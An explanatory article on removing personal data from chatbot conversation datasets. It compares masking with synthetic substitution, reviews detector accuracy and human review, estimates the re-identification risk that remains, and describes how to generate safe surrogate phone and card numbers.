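# Replacing personal data in conversation datasets with synthetic values, and the risk of re-identification that remains

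## What personal data conversations contain, and what it means to replace it

Synthetic substitution is a way to remove personal data from conversations before publishing them or training a language model on them. It replaces names, phone numbers, card numbers and similar values with invented values of the same kind, so the text still reads like something a person wrote. Masking is a simpler method that replaces each value with a blank or a label such as [NAME].

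People apply both methods to conversations with AI chatbots, because these conversations now reach people outside the companies that run the chatbots. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) reports that researchers receive the logs, some are published as datasets, courts order companies to keep them, and companies prepare them for advertising. Usually somebody has first removed the names and other explicit identifiers, on the assumption that the rest is harmless.

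### One message, masked and substituted

A direct identifier, such as a full name, phone number or passport number, points to one person by itself. An indirect identifier, which many papers call a "quasi-identifier", is a detail that many people share, such as a job, town or employer, but that singles someone out when combined with other details. The taxonomy in *What to Remember, What to Reveal* (2026), a benchmark for chatbot memory, adds confidential attributes, such as a medical condition or family status. A diagnosis may not identify anyone, but it is often the reason being identified causes harm.

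Take an invented user, Maria Kowalczyk, a night-shift nurse who asks a chatbot to help her dispute a card payment. She writes:

> I'm Maria Kowalczyk and I need a letter disputing a card payment of 389 dollars for a kennel heater. The card is 4111 1111 1111 1111 and my phone is 555-0142. For proof of identity, the bank can have my staff page at the clinic, oakfieldclinic.example/staff/m-kowalczyk, and my passport number, XQ1234567. I'm a nurse on nights, so I can't call them during the day. I breed a rare sheepdog and no shop in my town of 40,000 sells kennel heaters, so I ordered online.

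(The card number is one that programmers use to test payment software, and North American phone companies set aside numbers like 555-0142 for fiction.) After masking, the message looks like this:

> I'm [NAME] and I need a letter disputing a card payment of 389 dollars. The card is [CARD] and my phone is [PHONE]. For proof of identity the bank can have my staff page at the clinic, [LINK], and my passport number, [PASSPORT]. I'm a nurse on nights so I can't call them in the day. The payment was for a kennel heater. I breed a rare sheepdog and my town of 40,000 has no shop for that, so I ordered online.

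And after synthetic substitution:

> I'm Joanna Reyes and I need a letter disputing a card payment of 389 dollars. The card is 4012 8888 8888 1881 and my phone is 555-0187. For proof of identity the bank can have my staff page at the clinic, fernhillclinic.example/staff/j-reyes, and my passport number, XT7045518. I'm a nurse on nights so I can't call them in the day. The payment was for a kennel heater. I breed a rare sheepdog and my town of 40,000 has no shop for that, so I ordered online.

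The invented values, such as "Joanna Reyes", are called surrogates. A real identifier that the software misses and leaves in the released text is a leak. If the software had missed the phone number, any reader of the masked version would know that 555-0142 was genuine, because it would appear beside four labels. In the substituted version it would appear among four invented values, and a reader might take it for a fifth. Researchers call this effect hiding in plain sight.

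The last three sentences are identical in all three versions. Software that looks for names and numbers would not mark a nurse, a night shift or a dog. But if one resident in a hundred is a nurse and one nurse in five works nights, the town has about 80 night nurses, and very likely only one of them breeds that sheepdog. Somebody who compared the message with a public list of breeders might find her. Linkage is matching details in a released text with other information to identify a person or join records. Re-identification occurs when the match establishes who a person in a supposedly anonymous dataset is.

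### What people tell chatbots

Maria's message is unusual in containing five direct identifiers. Zaman and Garimella collected complete ChatGPT histories from volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan and used a language model to label all 1,242,109 user messages. The model flagged 34.5 percent of them as containing personal information. Of the flagged messages, 25 percent were labeled as job and education, 19 percent as lifestyle and habits, 12 percent as mental state and personality, and 11 percent as location. Only 2.0 percent were labeled as personal identifiers and 1.9 percent as account credentials, together about 16,600 messages, or just over 1 percent of all user messages.

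That figure is probably too low. The category shares add up to 100 percent, so each flagged message has only one label, and a message about a job that also names the boss may count only as "job". But even if the true figure were several times higher, replacing names and numbers would still miss most of the personal information.

Other collections contain similar personal data. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues asked 300 people in the United States and Europe to request their ChatGPT histories under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, and donate them. A language model found personal data in 35 percent of the conversations and 22 percent of the turns (a turn is a prompt and its answer). The most common types were locations, family and friends, health, and business projects. The percentages are rough, because the model's personal data labels were right 79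 percent of the time on a hand-checked sample. In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), a classifier marked explicit personal health information in 38,165 of 179,057 conversations. Direct clinical identifiers, such as patient numbers, appeared in 632, or about one for every sixty conversations that disclosed health information.

### Why a conversation is harder to clean than a form

A program can remove a phone number from a form by clearing the phone number box. In a conversation, the number may appear anywhere, so the program has to find it first. Zaman and Garimella found that the first half of a user's history contains, on average, 52 percent of the flagged messages, which is close to an even split. A user might mention a hospital in March and a dog in June, and a reviewer who sees one message at a time may not notice that the two details together could help identify the user.

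People also write about other people. If Maria adds that her husband signed for a parcel and that her manager refused her a day off, the dataset now includes two more people, neither of whom agreed to it. Users of WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations, had to consent to the release of their chats before they could begin, but the relatives and colleagues they wrote about were not asked.

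Conversations also contain personal data in the documents people paste into them. In *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) ran a commercial detector over samples of WildChat and found personally identifiable information in 48 percent of translation requests and 16 percent of code-editing requests. People who want a letter translated often paste all of it, including names and reference numbers. The requests included whole business emails, a teacher's reference for a named student, and code containing live access keys. The team dropped the detector's passport category because it produced too many false positives, but one of the strings it had flagged was a real passport number.

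Mireshghallah and colleagues detected some kind of personal data in over 70 percent of WildChat queries, even though the dataset had already been cleaned once. Most of these detections were names of people or organisations. Many of the names belonged to characters in stories that users had asked for, and the detector sometimes mistook pieces of code for links. The rarer types, such as email and street addresses, were almost all correctly detected, and many belonged to real people. The earlier cleaning had relied on Presidio, an open-source tool from Microsoft, which often missed poorly formatted values, and these are common in chat. A user named Maria Kowalczyk, for example, may well misspell her surname as "Kowalcyzk" when typing on her phone.

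### From raw text to release

Substitution takes six steps.

1. Detect the personal data. A detector, meaning software that marks the passages of a text holding personal data, scans the conversation. Its recall is the share of the identifiers present that it finds. A detector that marks four of Maria's five values has a recall of 80 percent.
2. Assign each marked passage a type: name, card, phone, link, passport. The type settles what kind of value may go in its place.
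3. Generate a surrogate of that type.
4. Write the surrogate back consistently. This takes a replacement table, a record of which surrogate stands for which real value and over how much text it applies: one message, one conversation, or everything one user ever wrote. If Maria signs her third message, the signature must read Joanna Reyes too.
5. Review the result by hand, in full or in part.
6. Release it, and decide what else goes out with the words, such as dates, countries or device details.

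Some systems combine several steps into one. In *Anonymous-by-Construction*, Albanese, Ronco and D'Ippolito (2026) give a language model running on the organisation's own computers a single instruction to find and replace names, usernames, addresses and all numbers, including dates. In the instruction's examples, John Doe becomes David Smith, an email address based on the old name becomes one based on the new name, and a six-digit number becomes another six-digit number.

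They give the model the instruction one utterance at a time, with its randomness turned off so that the same input gives the same output. This setting alone cannot guarantee that Maria stays Joanna for a whole conversation, because the same name in a different sentence is a different input. A replacement table can guarantee this, and it can also reverse the substitution. Albanese and colleagues use a table this way when they check a model's answers on substituted text against its answers on the original. For as long as somebody holds such a table, European law may treat the dataset as pseudonymised, a weaker status than anonymous.

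Numbers need the same consistency. If $389 becomes $412 in Maria's message, it also has to become $412 in the bank's reply that she pastes in, and any total that includes it has to change too. In a published collection of sales calls, a customer describes an audience as "mostly female, 90-30 split". It looks as though somebody replaced only one of the two numbers, but the speaker or transcriber could also have made a mistake.

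*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes a sensible way to review the results of an automated scan. The researchers read every query the scan had flagged and a random sample of the rest. Reading the flagged queries shows how often the scan raises a false alarm, but finding what it missed requires reading unflagged ones.

### What four released datasets did

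LMSYS-Chat-1M is a dataset of a million conversations from a website where visitors try out and compare chatbots. In the paper that introduced it, *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) write that the text is raw and that they did their best to remove whole conversations containing personally identifiable information. They do not describe masking, but in the files, placeholders such as NAME_1 replace names and each conversation has a flag for redaction, as *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) notes.

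Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) used Presidio together with a name-recognition tool and their own rules to remove names, phone numbers, emails, card numbers and links from the WildChat dataset. They name ten languages that this covered and count 68 in the data. They also released each user's state and country, browser details and a hashed IP address (a scrambled code that is always the same for the same address), and acknowledge that researchers could use these to connect conversations by the same user.

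Call Playbook, which the sales-software company Gong built from 50 recorded business calls, replaces identifying details with fictional ones. In *Distilling Examples into Task Instructions*, Rotman, Kopilov and colleagues (2026) had a trained annotator mark names, organisations, products, locations, contact details and numbers. They then used simple rules to search for capitalised words and digits, and a language model to look for anything still missed. They replaced every item found, drawing numbers from a similar range. Finally, they used a language model to reword the transcripts sentence by sentence, so that the text would keep its meaning but lose the speakers' own phrasing.

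*CompanionBench* (Liu, Chai and colleagues, 2026) tests how well chatbots provide emotional company, using de-identified private conversations. It replaces names with role references such as "the user's mother". Unlike a label or an invented value, a role reference is a true statement with the identity left out. The team chose role references because a conversation about a mother makes little sense when a code replaces her name.

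| Dataset | Paper | What happened to the identifiers | What stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Zheng and colleagues | Some conversations removed whole; placeholders for names in the released files | The users' own wording |
| WildChat | Zhao and colleagues | Names, phone numbers, emails, card numbers and links removed | The users' own wording; state, country, browser details, hashed IP address |
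| Call Playbook | Rotman and colleagues | Fictional alternatives, then every sentence reworded | Job titles, roles, percentages |
| CompanionBench | Liu and colleagues | Role references for names; similar places for real ones; contact details, employers and schools removed | Emotional tone and relationships |

These procedures would change Maria's message in very different ways. LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat would produce something close to the masked message above, keeping her job as a nurse and the sheepdog. Call Playbook would rename her Joanna Reyes and reword the message, but she would still be a nurse because job titles stay. CompanionBench would call her "the user", move her to a comparable town, replace her age (if she had mentioned it) with an age band, and delete the clinic. Of the four groups, only Liu and colleagues also list combinations of indirect identifiers among the things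 to remove. That ought to catch a night nurse who breeds rare dogs, provided somebody notices that the combination is rare.

The extra protection limits how the data can be used. In CompanionBench, 417 of the 500 Chinese–English pairs derive from real conversations, but none is a transcript, so researchers can't use them to study how people actually write to chatbots. Reviewers read all 1,000 released texts and found no remaining personal data. CompanionBench includes no recall figure, so how much personal data reviewers typically miss in such texts remains unmeasured.

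## Finding personal data by software and by human review

An undetected identifier appears unchanged in the released dataset. Software does most of the searching, because few publishers can read a million conversations by hand. Some detectors match the format of a number, some recognise names from the surrounding words, and some use a language model to judge a whole passage. Each kind misses different identifiers, so many systems combine them, and people then read part of the result.

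### Recall, precision and leaks

Besides recall, researchers report a detector's precision, the share of the passages it marks that really are identifiers. Suppose a dataset contains 100,000 identifiers and a detector has a recall of 97 percent. It finds 97,000 and misses 3,000. If its precision is 80 percent, those 97,000 are 80 percent of the 121,250 passages it marked, so it also marked about 24,000 harmless passages. Researchers often combine precision and recall into an F1 score, their harmonic mean, which is high only when both are high.

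F1 weights false alarms and misses equally, but misses do much more harm in a released dataset. A false alarm might replace a product name with an invented one and make the text a little worse, while a miss can leave somebody's phone number in the published text. A detector with a better F1 can easily be the worse choice if it misses more personal data.

The 97 percent figure is realistic. In *Morpheus* (2026), a test on Greek hospital notes, the software removed 7,666 of 7,937 identifiers, or 96.6 percent, and left 271. It removed 98.5 percent of the direct identifiers but 93.4 percent of the indirect ones.

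If every conversation had five identifiers and those 3,000 leaks fell at random, about 14 percent of conversations (1 − 0.97⁵) would contain at least one. Real misses tend to cluster. *De-identification of child protection intake reports using relationship-based replacement (DI-REBAR)* describes software that took the names to replace from each case's structured record. The records did not include nicknames, so a child's nickname could be missed every time it appeared. Recall ranged from 61 to 100 percent depending on the type of identifier.

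### Patterns and check digits

A pattern describes the shape of a value, such as sixteen digits in groups of four, and a program marks everything that fits. Card numbers, international bank account numbers and many national identity numbers also carry check digits, which let a program test whether a number could be genuine. For a sixteen-digit card, the program doubles every second digit starting with the first, subtracts nine from any result above nine, and adds up all the digits. In Maria's card number, 4111 1111 1111 1111, the doubled four gives 8, the seven doubled ones give 14 and the other eight ones give 8. The total is 30, a multiple of ten, so the number passes. This check removes about nine in ten of the sixteen-digit strings that match the pattern by chance.

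The check also causes misses. If Maria mistypes one digit, her number fails, and a detector that requires the check leaves it in the text, one digit away from the real one. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (Hsu and Berlin, 2026) instead classifies a number by what the writer says about it. Under its rules, 1234-5678-9012-3456 is a card number if the writer calls it one, even though it fails the check, and 4111 1111 1111 1111 is not a card number if the writer calls it an order number.

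Few methods outperform patterns at finding values with a fixed form. *Hardening x402* (2026) tested patterns on the descriptions attached to automated payments. They found almost all email addresses, bank account numbers, card numbers and US Social Security numbers, with no false alarms. They found only 78 percent of phone numbers, because they missed the ones written without spaces or dashes. They found no personal names, since no pattern can list every name.

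Results on scanned documents are more mixed. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a collection of 400,000 scanned documents, compared four widely used tools with the researchers' own annotations of 1,773 documents. Presidio caught 97 percent of the documents that contained a Social Security number, Google's tool 93 percent, Amazon's 77 percent and Microsoft Azure's 70 percent. None of the tools could detect seven of the eleven kinds of sensitive information the researchers recorded, so they annotated the documents by hand.

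Patterns also match a lot of text that is not personal data. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026) reports that a phone pattern matched 1,275,862 strings in the Pile, a large collection of text for training language models. Based on a sample checked by hand, the researchers estimated that about 278,000 of these, or just over one in five, were real phone numbers. The estimate for email addresses was about three in four. The problem is worst in conversations full of numbers. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) reports that general-purpose tools mistook mathematical notation for identifiers and removed too much of the mathematics from tutoring chats.

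### Named-entity recognition

Named-entity recognition (NER) can find personal data that patterns miss, such as names. A model learns from text in which people have marked the names of persons, organisations and places, and then marks names in new text. It relies partly on the surrounding words, so it can recognise the name in "I'm Kowalczyk and I need a letter" even if it has never seen that name before. Presidio finds names with an NER model and most numbers with patterns.

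NER often misses names that appear without their usual context. In the payment descriptions of *Hardening x402*, it found only 55 percent of the names, because many of them were inside web addresses. In Maria's message, a model may likewise recognise her surname after "I'm" but miss it in the link to her staff page.

Software has further difficulties with online writing. Kołos, Okulska and colleagues (2023) collected 691,662 posts from Wykop.pl, a Polish discussion site, for *BAN-PL*. Their tools for finding personal data did not recognise pseudonyms, had trouble with names that users had altered on purpose or by accident, and could not tell living people from fictional or historical ones.

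Braun and Matthes (2024), in *AGB-DE*, wanted to hide which companies had written 93 German consumer contracts. Their patterns for email addresses, links, phone numbers and postcodes worked very well. Many standard NER tools did not, and Braun and Matthes still had to go through the text by hand after choosing the best one.

| Type of name | Removed by software | Removed afterwards by hand | Implied recall of the software |
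|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 724 | 1,338 | 35% |
| Cities | 418 | 38 | 92% |
| Streets | 53 | 85 | 38% |

The last column assumes that the manual round found everything and that the software made no false alarms, so the true recall is probably a little lower. Company names are especially hard to find because a company can have almost any name.

### Language models as detectors

Researchers use language models to detect personal data in two ways. They can retrain a small model to label each token (a word or piece of a word) as personal or not, which is fast and takes little compute. They can also ask a large chatbot model to list the identifiers in a text, which is slower but needs no further training.

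In *Multi-Token Completion for Text Anonymization*, Madaan, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) trained Longformer, a language model that can take in long documents, on 1,014 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights and tested it on 127 others. Longformer found 91 percent of the passages that human annotators had marked, with a precision of 74 percent. Presidio with its default settings found 71 percent, with a precision of 44 percent. The comparison puts Presidio at a disadvantage, because Longformer was trained on the same kind of document and 93 percent of the marked passages in the collection were indirect identifiers. Still, a publisher who relied on Presidio alone for such judgments would release more than a quarter of the marked passages, and one who relied on Longformer alone would release almost a tenth.

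*REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on 1,000 invented records in 25 languages, covering 51 types of personal data. The gap between Presidio and the language models was widest for incomplete mentions, such as an initial with a surname or the last four digits of a number. Presidio found 2 percent of these, GPT-4.1 found 78 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 84 percent. For the most sensitive types, they found 7, 74 and 77 percent respectively. A language model wrote the records, which may favour language models, and Presidio's categories cover only some of the 51 types. But people do write incomplete names such as "J. Smith" in conversations, and a tool that needs the full form will miss them.

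A detector must be fast to screen millions of conversations. Hsu and Berlin built a small one, with 141 million parameters, that looks for twelve kinds of identifier. They set its thresholds on 100,000 WildChat conversations so that, for each kind, it would wrongly flag at most one conversation in a thousand. With those thresholds, it found 98 percent of the card numbers and 90 percent of the phone numbers in one synthetic benchmark. Across card, Social Security and tax numbers, its recall was 100 percent in English but 65 percent in Hindi and Telugu.

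They also noticed that competing detectors often found a number but gave it the wrong type. One labeled a German card number as a tax number, and another labeled it as a phone number. Masking would hide the number either way, but substitution based on the second label would replace the card number with a fake phone number, which wouldn't make sense in a card payment.

### OpenAI Privacy Filter

Privacy Filter is a personal-data detector that OpenAI released in April 2026 for anyone to download, run and retrain. According to its model card (OpenAI, 2026), it is a language model converted to label tokens. It has 1.5 billion parameters but uses only about 50 million for each token, so it can run on a laptop or in a web browser. A publisher can therefore clean conversations without sending them to anyone else. The model marks eight categories: private persons, addresses, email addresses, phone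 numbers, links, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. Users can adjust it to mark more text, which raises recall, or less, which raises precision.

The account number category covers card and bank numbers, and OpenAI also counted passports and driving licences there in its tests. This is fine for masking, but substitution needs a further step to determine whether to replace Maria's XQ1234567 with a surrogate passport number or a surrogate bank number.

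On PII-Masking-300k, a synthetic benchmark in six European languages, Privacy Filter had a recall of 98.0 percent and a precision of 94.0 percent. OpenAI considered the precision figure unfair because the benchmark's creators had left some identifiers unlabeled. A reasoning model classified about 10,000 of the disputed passages as missing labels. People checked 100 of these decisions and agreed with all of them. No longer counting those passages as errors raised precision to 96.8 percent.

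OpenAI's other tests are more informative for conversations. In one, its researchers varied whether a value came with a description of what it was. A phone number might follow the words "This is my home landline number", come before them, or appear without them.

| Type of value | Recall, clue before | Recall, clue after | Recall, no clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone number | 92% | 57% | 32% |
| Email address | 100% | 97% | 96% |
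| Name | 99% | 96% | 89% |
| Address | 41% | 37% | 21% |
| All eight categories | 86% | 71% | 58% |

Chat users often answer a question with a bare value. If a chatbot asks for Maria's number and she types only "555-0142", a program that checks her messages one at a time misses the clue in the previous turn. Checking the whole conversation at once would help, though the program could still miss a distant clue. Privacy Filter accepts about 128,000 tokens, but each of its eight layers connects a token only with the 128 on either side, so a clue can influence a value at most about 1,000 tokens away. OpenAI tested a version of this problem, in which a writer announces a code word for an account number and gives the number much later, and found that recall fell as the distance grew.

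Disguised values were also harder to detect. Recall was 63 percent for values with odd spacing, 67 percent for numbers spelled out as words, and 69 percent for values that the text described as something else, such as a sequence of dice rolls. But it was 98 percent for email addresses with "at" and "dot" written out. On invented sentences in thirteen further languages, recall ranged from 80 percent in Hausa to 93 percent in Portuguese.

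*OpenAI Privacy Filter* (Uppala, 2026) reports lower scores from an outside test of the model on 32 datasets in 14 languages. The test counted a mark as correct only if it began and ended in exactly the right place. F1 was 0.86 on a benchmark similar to OpenAI's and 0.46 on invented medical consultations, where the model found 82 percent of the personal data but only a third of its marks were correct. Presidio's F1 scores on the same two datasets were 0.43 and 0.27. Averaged over five datasets, Privacy Filter did best on emails and phone numbers and worst on names and addresses.

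Uppala also found F1 close to zero on personal names in Farsi and Ukrainian, although OpenAI measured 89 percent recall for Russian. The model's design probably explains part of this gap, because OpenAI trained it to mark private persons and many of the names in Uppala's general text belong to public figures. But it can't explain the whole gap, since F1 for English names was 0.40 on the same kind of text. Privacy Filter needs testing on Ukrainian conversations before anyone relies on it for them.

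OpenAI warns in the model card that the model may miss uncommon names, initials and names that follow regional customs. It advises against treating the model as a guarantee of anonymity and recommends keeping human review for medical, legal, financial, educational and government text.

### RAT-Bench: measuring risk instead of recall

Recall treats a missed gender and a missed date of birth as equal errors, though a date of birth is far more useful for identifying someone. *RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures how many people an attacker could still identify after a tool has cleaned the text.

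The researchers chose people from US census records whose combination of five details, such as birth date, occupation and state, almost certainly singled them out in the whole population. They gave each person one invented direct identifier, such as a phone number, and had GPT-4.1 write a medical appointment, a chatbot conversation or a meeting that mentioned all six details. After each of 12 tools had cleaned the texts, a language model tried to recover the details. If it recovered the direct identifier, the person counted as re-identified. Otherwise, the researchers used the census data to calculate the probability that a match on the recovered details would be the right person, and counted the person as re-identified if that probability was above one in five.

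| Tool | Re-identified, identifiers in standard form | Re-identified, identifiers in non-standard form |
|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 100% | 98% |
| Azure | 22% | 33% |
| Presidio | 41% | 77% |
| Scrubadub | 37% | 89% |
| GPT-4.1 with Anthropic's prompt | 26% | 58% |
| Average of 12 tools | 44% | 69% |

Azure did best, partly by deleting a lot of harmless text. When identifiers were in standard form, most tools removed the phone number or email address, and the remaining risk came mainly from the indirect identifiers. When they were in non-standard form, the NER tools often missed the direct identifier. Non-standard form means slang, unusual formatting or a partly hidden value, much like the disguised values in OpenAI's tests.

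These percentages describe people the researchers chose for being easy to single out, so they overstate the risk for an average chatbot user. They are more useful for comparing tools, and they show that a tool can do much worse in one language than in another. Presidio's figure for standard-form identifiers was 48 percent on a smaller English set and 88 percent on the same kind of text in Spanish. GPT-4.1's figure was 24 percent in English and 26 percent in Spanish.

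Krčo and colleagues also tried a method in which one language model rewrites the text and another attacks it, until the attacks fail. Only 2 percent of the people in standard-form texts remained identifiable when the researchers specified the exact 15 kinds of detail to protect, compared with 56 percent when they used Presidio's general list. A publisher of real conversations doesn't have the exact list, so it can't achieve the 2 percent rate in practice.

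### When the answer key is wrong

Every recall figure depends on people having marked the true identifiers, and people miss some. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026) reports that annotators of hospital notes systematically overlooked operating room codes, hospital abbreviations and building names. On ten notes, the same software had a recall of 97 percent against the original annotations and 85 percent against the corrected ones. A prompt that told the language model about these local terms raised recall to 98 percent.

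*Harnessing Moderate-Sized Language Models for Reliable Patient Data Deidentification* reports that language models found personal data in 65 of 2,066 emergency department notes (about 3 percent) that people had classed as free of identifiers.

Answer keys can also label strings as personal data when the text doesn't support the label. One popular benchmark labels "YV9022888" as a passport number in a sentence that only tells somebody not to forget to bring it. When Hsu and Berlin had a language model relabel the benchmark and drop cases like this, their detector's recall on Social Security numbers rose from 24 to 92 percent without any change to its output. Two other language models agreed with the new labels on only about 70 percent of the disputed cases they examined. With this much disagreement over labels, small differences between detectors are meaningless. And if "YV9022888" really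 is somebody's passport number, a detector that requires a clue word will leave it in the data.

### Which conversations people read

People can read all of a small dataset, but for a large one the publisher has to choose which conversations they read. It makes sense to choose those where a leak would do the most harm and those where detectors do worst. These include conversations about health, sex and crime, because people can lose a job or a family if such details are disclosed. European law gives such data extra protection, and Vats and colleagues put it in their most sensitive tier. Conversations by or about minors should also be included, and the nicknames in the child protection reports show that software can miss the name everyone uses. Conversations with pasted documents belong in the review too, because the documents often name other people.

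A classifier can sort conversations into these groups, but even people find the boundaries unclear. In *REDACT*, two annotators matched the benchmark's labels for the type of personal data 99 percent of the time, but their agreement score for how sensitive an item was was 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A publisher should therefore send doubtful cases to review as well.

One reader is rarely enough to find all the personal data. In *Development of an Open-Source Annotated Glaucoma Medication Dataset From Clinical Notes*, two ophthalmologists read 480 notes that software had already cleaned and found ten remaining identifiers: seven names of private clinics, two mistyped dates and an address. A second reader can also check the first reader's work. *The OpenDeID corpus for patient de-identification* compared three ways of organising annotators on hospital pathology reports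 and found this arrangement the most efficient, with no significant loss of quality.

Suh, Le and colleagues (2025) collected 695 conversations from 109 office workers for *SENSE-7*, a dataset about empathy in chatbots. The conversations covered subjects including mental health and problems at work. A language model proposed replacements for names, job titles and anything that could reveal the employer. Two of the researchers then reviewed each conversation independently and settled disagreements by discussion. They dropped 23 conversations, about 3 percent, because removing everything sensitive would have left them making too little sense. Some contained confidential information, and in others the user had polished a personal email over several turns, so the whole conversation was private.

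Dropping a text is often the right choice, and larger projects drop more texts. Kołos and colleagues released only 24,000 of their 691,662 Polish posts, about 3.5 percent. One annotator checked each post, and a more senior one verified the result.

### How much a clean sample proves

Suppose a publisher cleans a million conversations, reviewers read 3,000 chosen at random, and they find no leak. If a share *p* of the conversations contains a leak, the chance of finding none in 3,000 is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. This chance drops to 5 percent when *p* is about 0.001. The publisher can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that at most about 0.1 percent of the conversations contain a leak, so about 1,000 of the million could still contain one. By the rule of three, the upper limit after *n* conversations with no leak is about 3/*n*. To bring the limit down to 100 conversations, reviewers would have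 to read 30,000 and find no leak.

This calculation assumes that reviewers notice every leak in front of them. If they notice 80 percent, the limit rises to about 1,250 conversations.

A leak rate estimated from a random sample describes only the dataset as a whole. If 20,000 conversations in a dataset of one million are about health, a random sample of 3,000 will contain only about 60 of them. If reviewers find no leaks in those 60, then at 95 percent confidence the leak rate among health conversations could still be almost 5 percent, or nearly 1,000 conversations with a leak. A publisher who cares most about health conversations needs a separate, larger sample of them.

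When reviewers find a leak, fixing that one conversation isn't enough, because the leak usually reveals a type of error, such as failing to detect clinic names or dates with a missing digit. The publisher can adjust the software and run it on the whole dataset again. Reviewers then need a fresh sample, because the old one was used to improve the software and will look cleaner than the rest.

Comparing the leaks two reviewers find gives an estimate of how many both missed. Suppose the first finds 90 leaks and the second finds 80, including 72 of the first reviewer's 90. The second reviewer caught 80 percent of the leaks the first one found, so they probably caught about 80 percent of all leaks, which puts the total at about 100. Together the reviewers found 98, so about two remain. This estimate is too low when both reviewers overlook the same things, as the hospital annotators did with their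 building names.

### What reviewers can't do

A reader who spends two minutes on each conversation would need about 33,000 hours to review a million of them, or some eighteen years of full-time work. Having two people review each conversation doubles that. Software that marks passages in advance can save time, but on the OpenDeID reports, poor marks sometimes added work because reviewers had to correct them.

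Human review also exposes private text to more people. A user who told a chatbot about an abortion or a crime may mind a stranger reading it, even if nothing is published. The work is also hard on reviewers. The material that most needs a human reader includes child abuse and suicidal thoughts, and the Polish annotators had to read thousands of posts that moderators had removed as hateful or abusive.

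Reviewers can read the cleaned version instead of the original, which reduces their exposure to personal data. For *Automated de-identification of free-text medical records*, 14 people each read about 130 nursing notes that software had already scrubbed, looking only for what it had missed. This approach suits masked text. In substituted text, missed real values are hard to tell from surrogates, for reviewers as well as attackers, so reviewers need the surrogates labeled or highlighted.

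A reviewer can't know everything that somebody else could look up. In Maria's message, the card number is an obvious problem, but the sheepdog looks like small talk unless the reviewer knows that breeders appear on a public list. Kołos and colleagues concluded that removing every contextual clue to the people in their posts would have cut so much that it distorted the data. They masked surnames and pseudonyms but kept first names and the names of public organisations and political parties, because researchers need them to make sense of the posts.

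## Replacing phone numbers, card numbers, links and identity documents

Once a detector has marked Maria's phone number, card number, staff link and passport number, a program has to replace them. These values follow published formats, so the program can invent as many as it needs, but some of the invented values already belong to somebody.

### Phone numbers

The US numbering rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, *47 CFR Part 52*, give North American phone numbers the form NXX-NXX-XXXX, where N is a digit from 2 to 9 and X is any digit. This allows 800 × 800 × 10,000 = 6.4 billion numbers. Fakerer's *Faker.Phone.EnUs*, a programming tool that generates fake US numbers, follows similar format rules, but a well-formed number may be in use. If North Americans use 800 million numbers, one random number in eight belongs to somebody, and a dataset with 10,000 random numbers contains about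 1,250 that belong to strangers. Keeping Maria's area code to preserve her location can increase that share, because an area code has at most 8 million numbers and some have few unused numbers left.

Film and television producers faced this problem first, because viewers call the numbers they see on screen. *555 Line Numbers*, a page by the North American Numbering Plan Administrator (NANPA), lists 555-0100 to 555-0199 as non-working numbers for entertainment and advertising. Maria's surrogate, 555-0187, is in this range. Other 555 numbers are less safe, because directory assistance still uses 555-1212 and NANPA could reassign nearly 8,000 others that it has taken back.

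The British equivalents are in *numbers for drama*, a list from the phone regulator, Ofcom. It has 1,000 numbers for each of fifteen areas, 1,000 under a code that belongs to no area, and 1,000 mobile numbers, 07700 900000 to 900999. Ofcom will not give these to phone companies, because customers who got them might receive many unwanted calls. Ofcom's Joe Smithies explains in the BBC's *The 20,000 fake phone numbers* that producers want a number that suits the story, such as one with a Manchester code for a series set there. Substitution programs likewise need numbers that suit the conversation.

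The reserved ranges are small, however. With only 1,000 British mobile numbers available, two people out of 38 will more likely than not get the same surrogate. The sample mobile numbers in *Locale en_GB*, the documentation for the British version of the Python data generator Faker, all fall in this range. In a dataset with 10,000 British mobile numbers, each surrogate would replace about ten real numbers, and a researcher studying which people share a phone number would find connections that don't exist.

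A surrogate should also copy the way the person typed the number. Detectors miss oddly written numbers more often than tidy ones, so the real numbers left in a dataset tend to be oddly written. If every surrogate is tidy, "555 oh one 42" stands out as genuine. In *A Markov Chain Replacement Strategy for Surrogate Identifiers*, Osborne, Trotter and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this weakness in BRATsynthetic, their program for replacing identifiers in hospital notes. The program builds most surrogates from the type of identifier, so it can lose typos and unusual formats.

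### Card and bank account numbers

The last digit of a card number is a check digit, which a program has to calculate when it invents a number. Under the Luhn check, the doubling rule that detectors use, the first fifteen digits of Maria's card, 4111 1111 1111 111, add up to 29. The check digit is 1 because it brings the total to 30, the next multiple of ten. The first fifteen digits of her surrogate, 4012 8888 8888 188, add up to 89, so its check digit is also 1.

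The first six or eight digits of a card number identify the bank that issued the card. A program that keeps them reveals where Maria banks and makes collisions with real card numbers likely. If eight digits and the check digit are fixed, the other seven allow 10 million numbers. If the bank has issued 2 million cards under that prefix, one surrogate in five matches a real card. Keeping only the 4 that marks a Visa card leaves fourteen free digits. Even if 5 billion Visa cards existed, only one surrogate in 20,000 would match one.

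Payment companies also publish test card numbers, which no bank issues, and both card numbers above are examples. Only a few dozen test numbers are in common use, so a large dataset would repeat them often, and people who build online shops would recognise them.

People often mention only the end of a card number. If Maria later writes "the card ending 1111", the program has to change 1111 to 1881. Otherwise it releases the last four digits of the real card.

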